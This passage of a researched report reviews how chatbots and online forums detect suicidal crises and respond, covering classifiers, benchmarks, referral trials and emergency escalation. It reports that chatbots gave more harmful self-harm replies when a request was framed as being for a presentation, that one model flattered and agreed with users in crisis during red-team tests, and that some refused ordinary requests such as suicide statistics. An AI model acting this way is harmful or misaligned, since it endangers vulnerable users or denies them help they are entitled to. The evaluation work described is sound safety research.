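The effect of a false flag depends on what it triggers. Showing someone a helpline number they don't need does little harm, but having an employee read the conversation costs far more and intrudes on the person's privacy. At a company with 700 million weekly users, the detector in this example would flag about 67 million people a week. If the company wanted people to review these alerts, it would need a much more specific detector, which would probably miss more real cases.

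### Classifiers beside the chatbot

Many chatbots use a separate classifier to detect crisis messages. In December 2025, Anthropic described one that scans conversations on Claude.ai, the website for its chatbot Claude. If the classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, or a fictional scenario centred on suicide or self-harm, a banner appears with ways to reach a helpline or a trained professional.

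*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system for detecting crisis messages in Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot. The first stage turns each message into a set of numbers representing its meaning and flags messages that might indicate risk. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages. If it confirms the risk, the app shows a crisis banner and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

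Sword Health, a digital health company, has tested a similar design. Its second stage rules out metaphors, exaggeration and accounts of past events that involve no current risk, according to *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026). Supportiv's moderators also rule out false alarms, but they can ask the person what they meant, while the software in these second stages can only examine what the person has already written.

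A general-purpose language model can also act as the classifier. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) gave a model definitions and examples of several kinds of crisis, and told it to choose one label for each conversation and briefly explain the choice. The paper then compared the model's labels with those of human experts. The model needs no special training for this task, but the results can depend heavily on the wording of the instructions.

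*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) used a Llama model to check chatbots' replies. When prompted to judge the replies, the model called for a crisis resource in 55 of 65 that already contained one. When prompted only to report which facts were present, it found the resource in 54 of those 55.

### Detection by the chatbot itself

The chatbot can also recognise a crisis without a separate system. Companies train their models on examples of good responses to people in distress, and the model bases each reply on the whole conversation. Detection can determine which model replies. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which the company said applied safety guidelines more consistently.

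Stamatis and colleagues' study of Ash shows how a chatbot can make up for its classifier's mistakes. They sampled 20,000 real conversations from September and December 2025, from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the language model had flagged and the classifier had not.

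The psychologists confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. In 77 of them, Ash still gave the user crisis resources. The other three all concerned self-harm. In one, the user wrote only an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the session. In another, the user agreed to contact someone they knew, but Ash did not give a helpline number.

The classifier had caught 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged. Even if all of those were real cases, it found only 85% (456 of 536), close to the sensitivity of Supportiv's classifier.

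In September, the study's psychologists reviewed any conversation that the judge had flagged in at least one of its four readings. This produced more false positives than they could keep up with, so for December the team raised the threshold to three readings out of four.

To check the judge, psychologists also read 600 conversations chosen at random, without seeing the judge's or the classifier's results. They found six real cases. The judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations, so its precision was 55%. Six cases are too few to establish its sensitivity, which could be as low as 54%. Four of the six researchers worked for Slingshot AI.

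### Accuracy figures from 2025 and 2026

In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) compared a filter from Verily, the health technology company where most of them worked, with general-purpose filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA. They ran the filters on 1,800 simulated messages of their own and 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset on suicide and self-harm.

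| System | Test material | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 1,800 simulated messages | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| Verily's filter | 794 NVIDIA messages | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI's Omni Moderation | 1,800 simulated messages | 41.9% | 99.9% |
| OpenAI's Omni Moderation | 794 NVIDIA messages | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails | 1,800 simulated messages | 75.9% | 75.6% |
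| NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails | 794 NVIDIA messages | 90.7% | 88.6% |
| Sword Health's two-stage system | 662 simulated conversations | 92% | 85% |
| Language-model judge in the Ash study | 600 real conversations | 100% (6 of 6) | 99.2% |

OpenAI's low score of 41.9% covers simulated messages about eight kinds of crisis, including neglect and eating disorders, and its filter was not designed to detect all of them. It caught 68% of the messages about suicide, compared with 76% for NVIDIA's filter and 94% for Verily's. The OpenAI filter tested was for developers, so the results may be weak evidence of how well ChatGPT itself detects crises.

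Verily's 99.2% specificity is also less impressive than it looks, because the harmless messages in that test were about things like appointments, insurance bills and diet, which are easy to tell apart from a crisis. On the NVIDIA messages, specificity dropped to 85.9%. Nelson and colleagues calculated that if 0.5% of messages came from people in crisis, precision would be 38% at the higher specificity and 3.4% at the lower one. They conclude that even the best filters will raise many false alarms and that people need to check them.

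Sword Health's results have a related weakness. Five psychologists labelled the 662 simulated conversations and found a risk of self-harm or harm to others in 499. On a real service, harmless conversations would vastly outnumber risky ones, and if a system flagged 15% of the harmless ones, most of its flags would be false alarms. The false alarms in Sword Health's test appear to have concerned harm to others, however, since specificity for self-harm alone was 100%.

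The psychologists agreed fairly well on which conversations contained a risk, but less well on when it appeared. When they disagreed about the starting point, their answers were about two turns apart on average. Some of the software's apparent errors may therefore reflect real uncertainty about when a conversation becomes a crisis.

Filters can also check the chatbot's replies and could stop one that encourages suicide. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 258 transcripts of good and bad counselling between humans. OpenAI's filter caught 9% of the harmful or inappropriate counsellor replies, Google's caught 3% and Meta's caught 34%. Open encouragement of suicide is probably easier to detect than bad counselling, but the results suggest that these filters would miss subtler harm, such as agreeing with someone that their life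 is hopeless.

### Slang, role-play and indirect hints

Most simulated test messages are more direct than real ones. In Verily's set, 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger explicitly, and fewer than 9% contained slang or disguised language, such as "unalive" for killing oneself. A detector could therefore score well overall and still miss many of the messages that use slang. Its score also goes out of date as people invent new terms.

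Some people write about a crisis in a private code. One Ash user had set up a code in which symbols stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not flag the messages. Ash itself had the explanation from earlier in the conversation, so it interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources. A forum moderator who knew this user might have understood it too, but one who had just come on shift probably would not have.

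In role-play and fiction, the words may be clear, but the software still has to work out whether the user means them. Anthropic's classifier avoids part of this problem by also flagging fictional scenarios about suicide, so some people who are only writing a story see a crisis banner. On a companion app, where much of the conversation is fiction, such a rule could produce so many banners that users stop noticing them. Without it, the app would miss cases like the MIRROR-Eval conversation in which a Character.AI character narrated a man's plan as if it were a novel.

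Even a weak pretext can make some models more likely to give harmful replies. Stamatis and colleagues gave several models harmful requests about suicide and self-harm, then added that the information was for a presentation. Harmful replies rose from 0.4% to 10% for Ash's model, tested without its classifier, and from 13% to 58% for Moonshot's Kimi K2, but fell from 29% to 23% for GPT-5.2.

Indirect hints are probably the most common problem. The woman who wrote at 2:10 a.m. that everyone would have an easier time without her did not mention death, so a list of suicide-related words would miss her message. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested models in simulated conversations with people who had delusions and spoke either openly or vaguely. The models' average score for safety interventions was 2.89 when the danger was explicit and 1.55 when implicit. The models were also more likely to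 help with something harmful in the vague conversations.

### Signals that build up over a conversation

A message can be harmless by itself and worrying in context. Someone who mentions giving away a pet may just be moving house, but the same message is a warning sign if they wrote an hour earlier that they would not be around next month. A classifier that processes each message separately cannot detect that connection.

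In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and said it was working to make its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. By October it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

Anthropic's results for late 2025 also show a gap between short and long exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk and in 86% of conversations with several turns. The rates were 98.7% and 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 97.2% and 56% for the older Opus 4.1. The longer tests were also stricter because they checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered help without being overbearing, so a failure did not always mean that Claude had missed the crisis.

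Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that reviews technology for families, tested Claude in March 2026 using accounts representing teenagers. When the testers signalled a crisis, Claude showed crisis resources, and it kept its position when they pushed back or changed the subject.

Sword Health's system, which takes all earlier turns into account, detected crisis messages about as well in conversations of 19 or more turns as in those of 10 or fewer, so longer conversations are not necessarily harder. But the conversations averaged only 14 turns, and some people talk to the same companion for months.

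Risk can also build up across separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger in rare, high-risk cases. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. A forum moderator's notes about a member serve a similar purpose.

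OpenAI reports that its changes increased the rate of safe responses about suicide and self-harm by 50% within long conversations. Across separate conversations, the rate rose by 39% for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The company did not give the rates before and after, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. OpenAI also rated the accuracy of the summaries, which averaged 4.34 out of 5. A false summary of someone's suicidal thoughts could affect later conversations without the person knowing why.

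Better detection alone may not make replies safer. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested eight language models on messages that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in some tests told the model that the message expressed suicidal ideation. With this information, the models engaged with the person more often, but their replies did not reliably become less risky, and some may have become riskier.

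## What to say once a crisis is recognised

A chatbot can recognise a crisis and still reply unsafely, as Grok's results in MIRROR-Eval showed. People who support others through suicidal crises largely agree on what to say next, which provides a standard for judging chatbots.

### What moderators and peers do

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes a method called QPR ("question, persuade, refer"). Crisis lines use it, and ordinary people can learn it, much as they learn CPR. The helper asks whether someone is thinking of hurting themselves and has a plan, persuades them to accept help, and tells them where to find it. Combined with the other clinical practices in the primer, QPR gives a sequence of roughly five steps.

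A good reply begins by acknowledging what the person wrote. A moderator might reply to the woman who posted at 2:10 a.m.: "You can't sleep, and it feels as though everyone would have an easier time without you. I'm glad you told us." This takes her feeling seriously but doesn't agree that other people would be better off without her.

The moderator then asks directly whether she is thinking about killing herself and, if so, whether she has a plan. It is easy to answer a vague question vaguely, and a question like "you're not thinking of doing anything, are you?" encourages her to say no. The moderator can learn from her answer what she needs now, but cannot use it to predict what she will do. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years.

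Once she has answered, the moderator listens. Other members who have had nights like hers can help by saying so. SuicideWatch's ban on "tough love" and guilt-tripping applies here. The moderator can listen without accepting everything she says. Skilled clinicians acknowledge a patient's pain while gently questioning distorted beliefs, for instance by asking what makes her think her family would have an easier time without her.

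The conversation can then turn to reasons for living, such as family, plans or religious belief. These can protect someone even when the risks remain. It's probably better to ask the user what has kept her going than to suggest reasons. If a moderator tells her that her parents would be devastated, she may hear it as guilt-tripping.

Finally, they agree on a next step. The most thorough is a safety plan, a written list of her warning signs, coping strategies, people to contact and ways to make her surroundings safer. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan. At 2:10 a.m. the step may be small, such as waking her flatmate or phoning a crisis line while the moderator waits for her to write back.

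### What professional moderators are allowed to say

Many moderators cannot take a member through all of this. For *I Want to Be Stepping in More*, Perry, Lamont-Mills and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 paid moderators from three mental health organisations in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. All had qualifications in fields such as counselling, psychology, social work or communications, and ten belonged to a professional body. But their employers wanted most of the support to come from peers, and limited the moderators' role in a crisis to assessing the risk and directing the member to a crisis service.

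Moderators could ask about safety, show sympathy and pass on contact details, but they could not offer counselling. Anna, who had moved into a leadership role, said the organisation had to train moderators to "scale back a lot of their skills". Another moderator, Maria, described a member with a plan who had just spent hours on the phone to a crisis team and felt let down by it. The best Maria could suggest was that the member contact the same team again.

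The limits have practical reasons. Moderators usually don't know who or where a member is, and their professional licences may cover only one country or state. They also can't see or hear the member, and cannot be sure that someone who claims to be safe is telling the truth. They try to give enough information to keep the person safe without writing so much that the person stops reading.

Moderators also edit or remove details that could endanger other readers, and the writer may take this as a rejection. One moderator called the process "incredibly shaming". Another had received an email from a member who was leaving the forum because of it.

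The interviews show what moderators find frustrating, but not whether members would be safer if moderators did more. Perry and colleagues recommend letting moderators use more of their skills. The first author's five years as an online moderator may have influenced this view.

### Whether asking plants the idea

People often avoid asking directly about suicide for fear of putting the idea into someone's head. The review of youth suicide described earlier found no empirical basis for the belief that discussing suicide makes it more common. Gould and colleagues tested the effect of asking in a randomised trial published in 2005, in which more than 2,300 students at six high schools in New York State completed a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, students who had been asked about suicide were no more distressed or suicidal than the others. Among students with depression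 or a previous attempt, the questions seemed, if anything, to have helped slightly.

Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014 and found that none showed a significant increase in suicidal thoughts after asking people about them. This fits with the research on contagion, since a question about suicide contains no method, no story to identify with and no suggestion that death is a reasonable solution.

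These studies mostly involved questions from researchers or clinicians, and none involved a chatbot. People might be less likely to answer a chatbot honestly if they think a yes will end the conversation or alert someone, but that is not a reason to think the question would create the wish.

### DistressBench

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026) reported how 25 general-purpose models handled conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three messages in almost all of the others.

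Each conversation has its own checklist of about ten things a good reply should do or avoid, weighted by importance. A language model drafted most of the checklists, but clinicians reworded 88.5% of its items and added 1,731 more. The chatbot's score is the weighted share of items that its final reply satisfies.

A panel of three language models (Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged every item by majority vote. To check the panel, three clinicians judged replies from 75 of the conversations. The panel agreed with individual clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another (kappa 0.73 against 0.64).

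Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%. The median model scored 71.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41.2%. The clinicians' reference replies scored 98.7%, but unlike the chatbots, the clinicians had the checklist as they wrote.

| What the checklist items covered | Median model | Best model in that category |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shaming or condescension | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
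| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Practical steps to reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Stating that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The typical reply was therefore kind and harmless but did little to help the person through the next hour. The very low score for disclaimers matters less, because the drafting model put a disclaimer item in every checklist by default and clinicians gave it little weight. Replies hardly improved as the danger rose. The average score was 70.5% when the user was thinking about harm, 70.0% when planning it and 71.9% when acting on it.

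### How often chatbots offered no help

Nix (2026) writes in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that chatbots are good at spotting distress but "frequently fail to refer users to resources". This claim is probably based on the finding that models missed at least one resource item on the checklist in 35.3% of the conversations where they fully recognised the crisis. That finding is much less alarming than it sounds, since a chatbot could give the number of a crisis line and still miss an item.

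Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete conversations. The chatbot had suggested a source of human help in 94.5% of them and had named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. It had suggested no source of human help in 5.5%. If that rate holds for all the incomplete conversations, chatbots suggested no source of human help in about 2% of the conversations in which they recognised the crisis.

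The most common fault was making a general suggestion when the clinicians wanted a specific service or safety measure. Some chatbots also suggested help early in the conversation but not in their final reply, which the scoring counts as a failure. It may well be one for a user who reads only the newest message, though any phone number given earlier is still there if they scroll up.

### What the scores leave out

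Scoring replies against a checklist favours those that cover everything. Muse Spark's median reply was 747 words long, compared with 320 for the typical model. The model fell from first place to seventh when Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, though they think the adjustment goes too far because safety advice takes up space. But someone who has been awake half the night may not read 747 words, and the forum moderators were trying to avoid this kind of overload.

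Clinicians also disagreed about what makes a good reply. They barely agreed on whether they would send a given reply to the user (a kappa of about 0.05). They agreed more on individual items, but were often split over whether a reply had recognised the distress, perhaps because some wanted the chatbot to name it and others accepted a reply that acted on it without doing so. A high score therefore means that a reply contained what one clinician had asked for, which is only weak evidence of good care.

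In a separate test, Rein and colleagues showed 22 models one of their own replies next to one that satisfied an item they had missed. The models could usually tell which reply satisfied the item when they were given its wording. Without it, they usually judged their own reply to be better. This pattern accounted for 85% of the marks they had lost, so the shortfall may come more from the models' own standards for a good reply than from an inability to write a different one. The test can't show whether the models or the clinicians were right.

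DistressBench covers only English, assumes American crisis services and includes no companion apps. Its users follow a fixed script, so the chatbot's replies cannot upset or calm them.

### VERA-MH and the missing question

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) uses longer conversations in which a language model plays the user, which can reveal whether a chatbot ever asks about suicide. Researchers at Spring Health, the American mental health company that developed the test, checked it against clinicians' judgement (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*).

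One study simulated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five points: whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the person to human care, was supportive, and stayed within the limits of what an AI should do.

In only four of the 270 ratings for detection (1.5%) did raters judge that the chatbot had dangerously missed the risk. But in 144 of the 270 ratings for asking (53.3%), they found a high potential for harm because the chatbot had never established whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe.

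Failing to ask weakens the rest of the chatbot's response. If it doesn't ask the woman what she means by "another week", it might give her breathing exercises when she needs someone with her, or a list of emergency numbers when she needs sleep. This is also one of the easiest faults to correct, since asking takes a single sentence and the evidence suggests that it does no harm.

Other failures were less common. About 15% of the ratings for guidance to human care indicated potential for harm because the chatbot had not named a valid 24-hour crisis service. Of the ratings for the limits of AI, 10% did so because the chatbot had diagnosed the user with a condition.

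Bentley and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a language model could do the rating. The clinicians agreed with one another fairly well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement), and GPT-4o agreed with their consensus slightly better, at 0.81. However, the four language models tested as judges missed between 15% and 23% of what the clinicians considered potentially harmful. Although the clinicians' overall agreement was fairly high, their most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

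The six clinicians found the simulated users' way of communicating only somewhat realistic. Both the clinicians and the researchers worked for Spring Health. The chatbots were also old by the end of 2026, so the 53.3% may no longer apply to current ones.

*Between Help and Harm*, whose method of classifying crises appears in the previous section, also graded replies from five models on a scale from 1 (harmful) to 5 (appropriate). GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 gave few harmful replies, while GPT-4o mini and Grok 4 Fast gave more. All five had trouble with indirect signals and tended to give stock answers. The models were from 2025, and they replied to messages from existing datasets, not to people who could respond.

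### Relief and dismissal

People who have used a chatbot in a crisis often describe relief. Of the 53 people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed, 42 (79%) were satisfied with the conversation they remembered best. Many had mainly wanted to express their feelings without being interrupted or judged. One called the chatbot a "life-saving bridge" that had calmed them until they could phone their therapist in the morning. Afterwards, 60% tried a coping technique, sought professional care or talked to someone they knew.

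Stock messages about helplines made some respondents feel dismissed. One became frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to sleep. These accounts come from people who had chosen to use AI and were recalling a single memorable occasion, and only four were actively suicidal at the time. The accounts show that a referral can feel like a rejection, but they don't show how often this happens.

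Varadarajan and colleagues asked respondents to rank six possible replies to an explicit disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The favourite was to acknowledge the person and then show standard crisis resources. Immediately showing the resources ranked lower. Respondents disagreed about connecting the person to a human at once, with 22% ranking it first and 25% last.

People at greater risk had a weaker preference for replies that offered resources or a handover to a human. Respondents without suicidal thoughts ranked these replies an average of 1.3 places above those that kept the conversation going. The gap was about half a place among people with suicidal thoughts, and almost zero among those with two or more signs of high risk. Since this last group ranked both kinds of reply about equally, it would be wrong to conclude that people at high risk don't want to be told about help. The question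 was also hypothetical, and people might answer differently during a crisis.

Most people who had received a suggestion of professional or crisis support thought that chatbots should make such suggestions. They disliked generic or repetitive replies, which 81% of respondents had encountered and which were associated with worse outcomes after the conversation. People therefore probably feel dismissed less because they are given a phone number than because they are given it in place of an answer. Respondents also rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations as more important than warmth, which came last of seven qualities. Current chatbots already do well on warmth, so making them sound kinder may not be the most useful improvement.

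### Stopping the conversation or continuing it

Companies' public policies on responding to a crisis differed as of February 2026, according to a comparison by Saltz and Leibowicz. Google's policy was for Gemini to direct users to crisis resources without continuing the conversation if a message very probably concerned suicide or self-harm. OpenAI's was for ChatGPT to respond with empathy, suggest exercises that focus users' attention on their surroundings, and direct them to professional care.

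A company can check every word of a fixed message beforehand, while a chatbot that keeps talking might gradually start agreeing with a user that their life is hopeless. Rein and colleagues also published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to draw out bad behaviour from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and succeeded in 18. The most common problem was flattery or agreement during a crisis (15 conversations), followed by encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions (10 each). Long conversations gave this model many opportunities to fail, although the testers were not behaving like ordinary users and the labels don't show when each conversation went wrong.

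Continuing the conversation may also delay human help. In November 2025, Common Sense Media warned that a chatbot's empathetic tone could keep teenagers talking to it when they needed a person. Forums provide another argument for stopping. If organisations tell qualified counsellors to assess the risk and refer people elsewhere, it seems odd to let a chatbot with no qualifications or legal duty of care do more.

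Moderators on peer support forums can stay with a member while making a referral, and other members can keep replying. When a chatbot stops responding, nobody else is in the conversation. The user has just disclosed something very difficult and may conclude that telling anyone was a mistake. Forums that ban people in crisis create the same problem.

People in crisis are also often ambivalent. A clinician told Ajmani and colleagues that people may contemplate suicide and getting help at the same time, and the researchers argue that a chatbot should build on the thought of getting help. They propose "bridge conversations", in which the chatbot helps someone work out whom to contact, what to say and what makes reaching out hard. A phone number alone does not address those difficulties. For example, one of Varadarajan and colleagues' respondents feared that going into hospital would leave a husband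 with Alzheimer's disease without care.

An automatic filter can also react more to angry or chaotic language than to danger, and the blank screen it leaves is worse than a crisis message. In the DistressBench tests, Claude Fable 5 returned a blank final reply in 7.5% of attempts, compared with 1.7% for the newer Fable 5.1. The cause was apparently a filter, though the researchers couldn't tell whether it belonged to Anthropic or to the service through which they reached the model. Fable 5's replies were blank in 34% of attempts at conversations where the user was becoming increasingly agitated, but in fewer than 1% of those about planning a suicide.

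Cautious systems may also turn away people who are not in danger. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues in which Gemini did not answer when asked how many Americans die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT declined to recommend online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Judd and colleagues found that the open model OLMo 2 became less likely to invite further conversation as the user gave more signs of risk, whereas clinicians would normally become more likely to do so.

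Much of the dispute depends on what the person does after the chatbot gives them a number to call and ends the conversation. Stopping does little harm and may save a life if they call, but if they lie awake alone instead, the chatbot has removed the only listener they had. The next section covers how many people follow a referral.

The right response also depends on the chatbot. For companions as harmful as those in MIRROR-Eval, a fixed message is probably safer than another generated reply. A model that rarely gives harmful replies should probably continue the conversation, but only to ask about suicide, listen, and work towards putting the user in contact with another person. It can still drop a fictional character or refuse to discuss suicide methods as it keeps talking.

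None of the studies described here randomly assigned people in a crisis to a chatbot that stopped or one that continued, so this judgement rests on simulations, surveys and clinical practice. A company could start with a smaller test, comparing a crisis message that ends the conversation with the same message followed by a question about who could be with the person tonight. The company would measure whether the person reached anyone, since a longer conversation does not by itself show that the person is safe.

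## Getting a human being involved

A chatbot that shows someone the number of a crisis line has made a referral, and the person in crisis still has to contact the line. In a handover, a particular person, such as a counsellor, a moderator or a sister, learns about the crisis and can act on it.

ChatGPT refers users in crisis to helplines. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* explains that a partner, ThroughLine, supplies helplines for the user's location. OpenAI does not pass the conversation on, and the helpline counsellor cannot see the user's account. This protects privacy, but someone who has spent an hour explaining their situation to ChatGPT must explain it again to the counsellor.

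Chatbots usually suggest some source of human help once they recognise a crisis, so a lot depends on whether people follow the suggestion.

### Why people don't contact crisis lines

Every month, about 3,800 people take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch national suicide prevention helpline's website. About 70% score above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) asked people with severe suicidal thoughts who were not already likely to contact the helpline what stopped them.

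In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) asked a similar question of users of Koko, an anonymous app where people help one another reconsider stressful situations. Software or moderators had identified a possible crisis in these users' posts. Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the crisis services that Koko had just shown them. The others could choose several reasons for not being very likely to, while the Dutch respondents chose one.

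| Service | Reason | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Koko | I just want to chat | 53.1% |
| Koko | Don't want police called | 42.5% |
| Koko | Thoughts too intense | 30.7% |
| Koko | Don't trust professionals | 19.7% |
| Koko | Don't have a phone | 13.7% |
| Dutch helpline | My problems aren't serious enough | 27% |
| Dutch helpline | The helpline can't help me | 21% |
| Dutch helpline | Scared to talk about my feelings | 19% |
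| Dutch helpline | Would rather solve it myself | 12% |
| Dutch helpline | Scared that people will find out | 11% |
| Dutch helpline | Other reasons | 10% |

Showing the number again would not address any of these objections. Everyone who gave the most common Dutch reason had scored above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts. The woman who wrote at 2:10 a.m. might well think other callers deserve the counsellor's time more.

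Crisis lines also refer callers elsewhere, and many callers don't follow those referrals either. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* describes an American study in which 44% of the suicidal or distressed callers referred by a crisis line went on to use mental health care.

### The Koko trial

Jaroszewski and colleagues tested whether answering people's objections would lead more of them to use crisis services. In August and September 2017, Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app. The researchers followed the 1,580 who wrote a post that Koko classified as a crisis, 775 in the treatment group and 805 in the control group.

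Both groups saw a list of crisis services. The control group carried on using Koko as usual. A bot asked the treatment group how likely they were to try the services, and anyone who was not very likely saw a menu of common worries. Choosing one brought up a few sympathetic sentences and some facts. People who feared a visit from the police, for example, read that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

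Koko sent everyone a follow-up question five hours later, and 652 people (41.3%) answered. In the treatment group, 48.9% said they had tried one of the services, compared with 39.8% in the control group. The treatment group was 23% more likely to report trying one (95% confidence interval 3% to 46%), which is one extra person for every 11 who received the treatment. If everyone who didn't answer had not tried any of the services, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person for every 23.

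This is a useful effect for a few automated messages, but the measure is weak. The bot asked, "Did you try any of the resources I sent you?", and someone could say yes after only opening a link. People who had told Koko that they were not in crisis also said yes about 41% of the time. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of them had denied a real crisis, but some may also have said yes without talking to a counsellor. One of the three researchers had co-founded Koko.

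The trial also can't show that the facts persuaded anyone, because only the treatment group had to say how likely they were to seek help, and that question alone may have made them think about seeking it. There was no detectable difference between people who read about different worries, though the subgroups were small.

In the Dutch trial, both groups had to say what was holding them back from seeking help. The intervention group then read a message tailored to their answer, with quotes from counsellors and a person who had sought help, while the control group read general advice. Of the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the intervention group and 35.7% of the control group clicked the link to the helpline, a difference that was not significant. People who read the tailored message said they were slightly more likely to make contact later, but Van der Burgt and colleagues couldn't check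 whether they had because the helpline is anonymous.

Together, the trials suggest that asking people about their reluctance may matter more than the counterarguments. How the choice appears on the screen may matter too. The Dutch trial ended with two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". At least a fifth of the people who entered the trial clicked "helpline", about twice the usual rate for reaching the contact page, even though the trial excluded those keenest to call. Participants had volunteered for a study, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a chatbot could easily ask "Would you contact them now?" and then "What's putting you off?"

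### How forums escalate

Koko's procedure begins with software that classifies each post. If the software is more than 95% confident in its classification, no human reviews the post. Otherwise, three trained moderators review it independently, which takes 77 seconds on average. The bot then messages the writer privately, asks about suicidal thoughts, plans and past attempts, and shows crisis services as soon as the answers indicate high risk.

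Forums with staff can go further, in roughly this order:

1. A moderator writes to the member privately, asks whether they are safe and gives them crisis contacts. The moderator may also hide the post.
2. If the member remains at risk or doesn't answer, the moderator passes the case to a clinician on duty, where the service has one. The clinician may phone the member or someone close to them.
3. If the danger seems immediate and nobody can reach the member, the service calls the emergency services.

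The first step is a referral that involves a person, which is already more than a phone number on a screen. On Supportiv, where a moderator is in the chat, the referral began 71 seconds after the flag in active cases. Each later step takes more control away from the member.

Affinity, the Melbourne network for young patients, could take all three steps because it knew who its members were. Koko records no name, age or address, so its procedure ends with the list of crisis services. On the Swedish forum, members first had to work out where the young man was.

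Requiring names would make handovers easier, but it would drive away people who speak only because they are anonymous. Chatbot users are partly anonymous, since the company often has their email address and sometimes their phone number, but neither gives an ambulance crew their current location.

### Calling emergency services without consent

The case for calling emergency services against someone's wishes is that many suicidal crises are short and ambivalent, so a person who refuses help may be glad of it a few hours later. Less than an hour before he died, the Swedish man wrote that he was changing his mind.

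Social media companies already refer users to emergency services on a large scale. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) reports more than 19,000 such referrals from Facebook and Instagram in the previous year. In July 2026 the company said it was building the same ability for its chatbot, Meta AI, to cover adults and teenagers who appear to be at imminent risk. Meta does not say how many of the referrals involved someone in danger or what happened when responders arrived, so readers cannot judge from this figure how much the referrals helped.

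The main argument against involving a human is that people will stop talking. In the Koko results, 42.5% of the users who were reluctant to contact crisis lines gave fear of the police as a reason. Jaroszewski and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 40% of suicidal callers to crisis lines named fear of hospital as a barrier to care. But all of these people had already told somebody, so both figures leave out those who were too frightened to post or call at all.

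The Elon University respondent who confided in a chatbot but not in a therapist is an example of such silence. Nobody knows how many people would also stop confiding in a chatbot if it could send the police. Meta could find out by introducing its feature in some countries first and comparing how often users there and elsewhere mention suicidal thoughts.

Koko's reassurance that emergency visits are rare is true on average, but that average includes many people who contact crisis lines without being in immediate danger. Someone with a plan and no wish to stay safe presumably faces a much higher chance of a visit. A chatbot that quoted the average to that person would mislead them, and they might never trust a crisis line again.

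Calling emergency services without the user's consent seems justified when a trained person has read the conversation, the danger is immediate and nobody closer can reach the user. An automated flag is not enough, because real crises are so rare that most flags are likely to be false alarms. The company should also tell users this rule in advance so that they know what may happen if they disclose a crisis, even though some will say less as a result.

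### Trusted Contact

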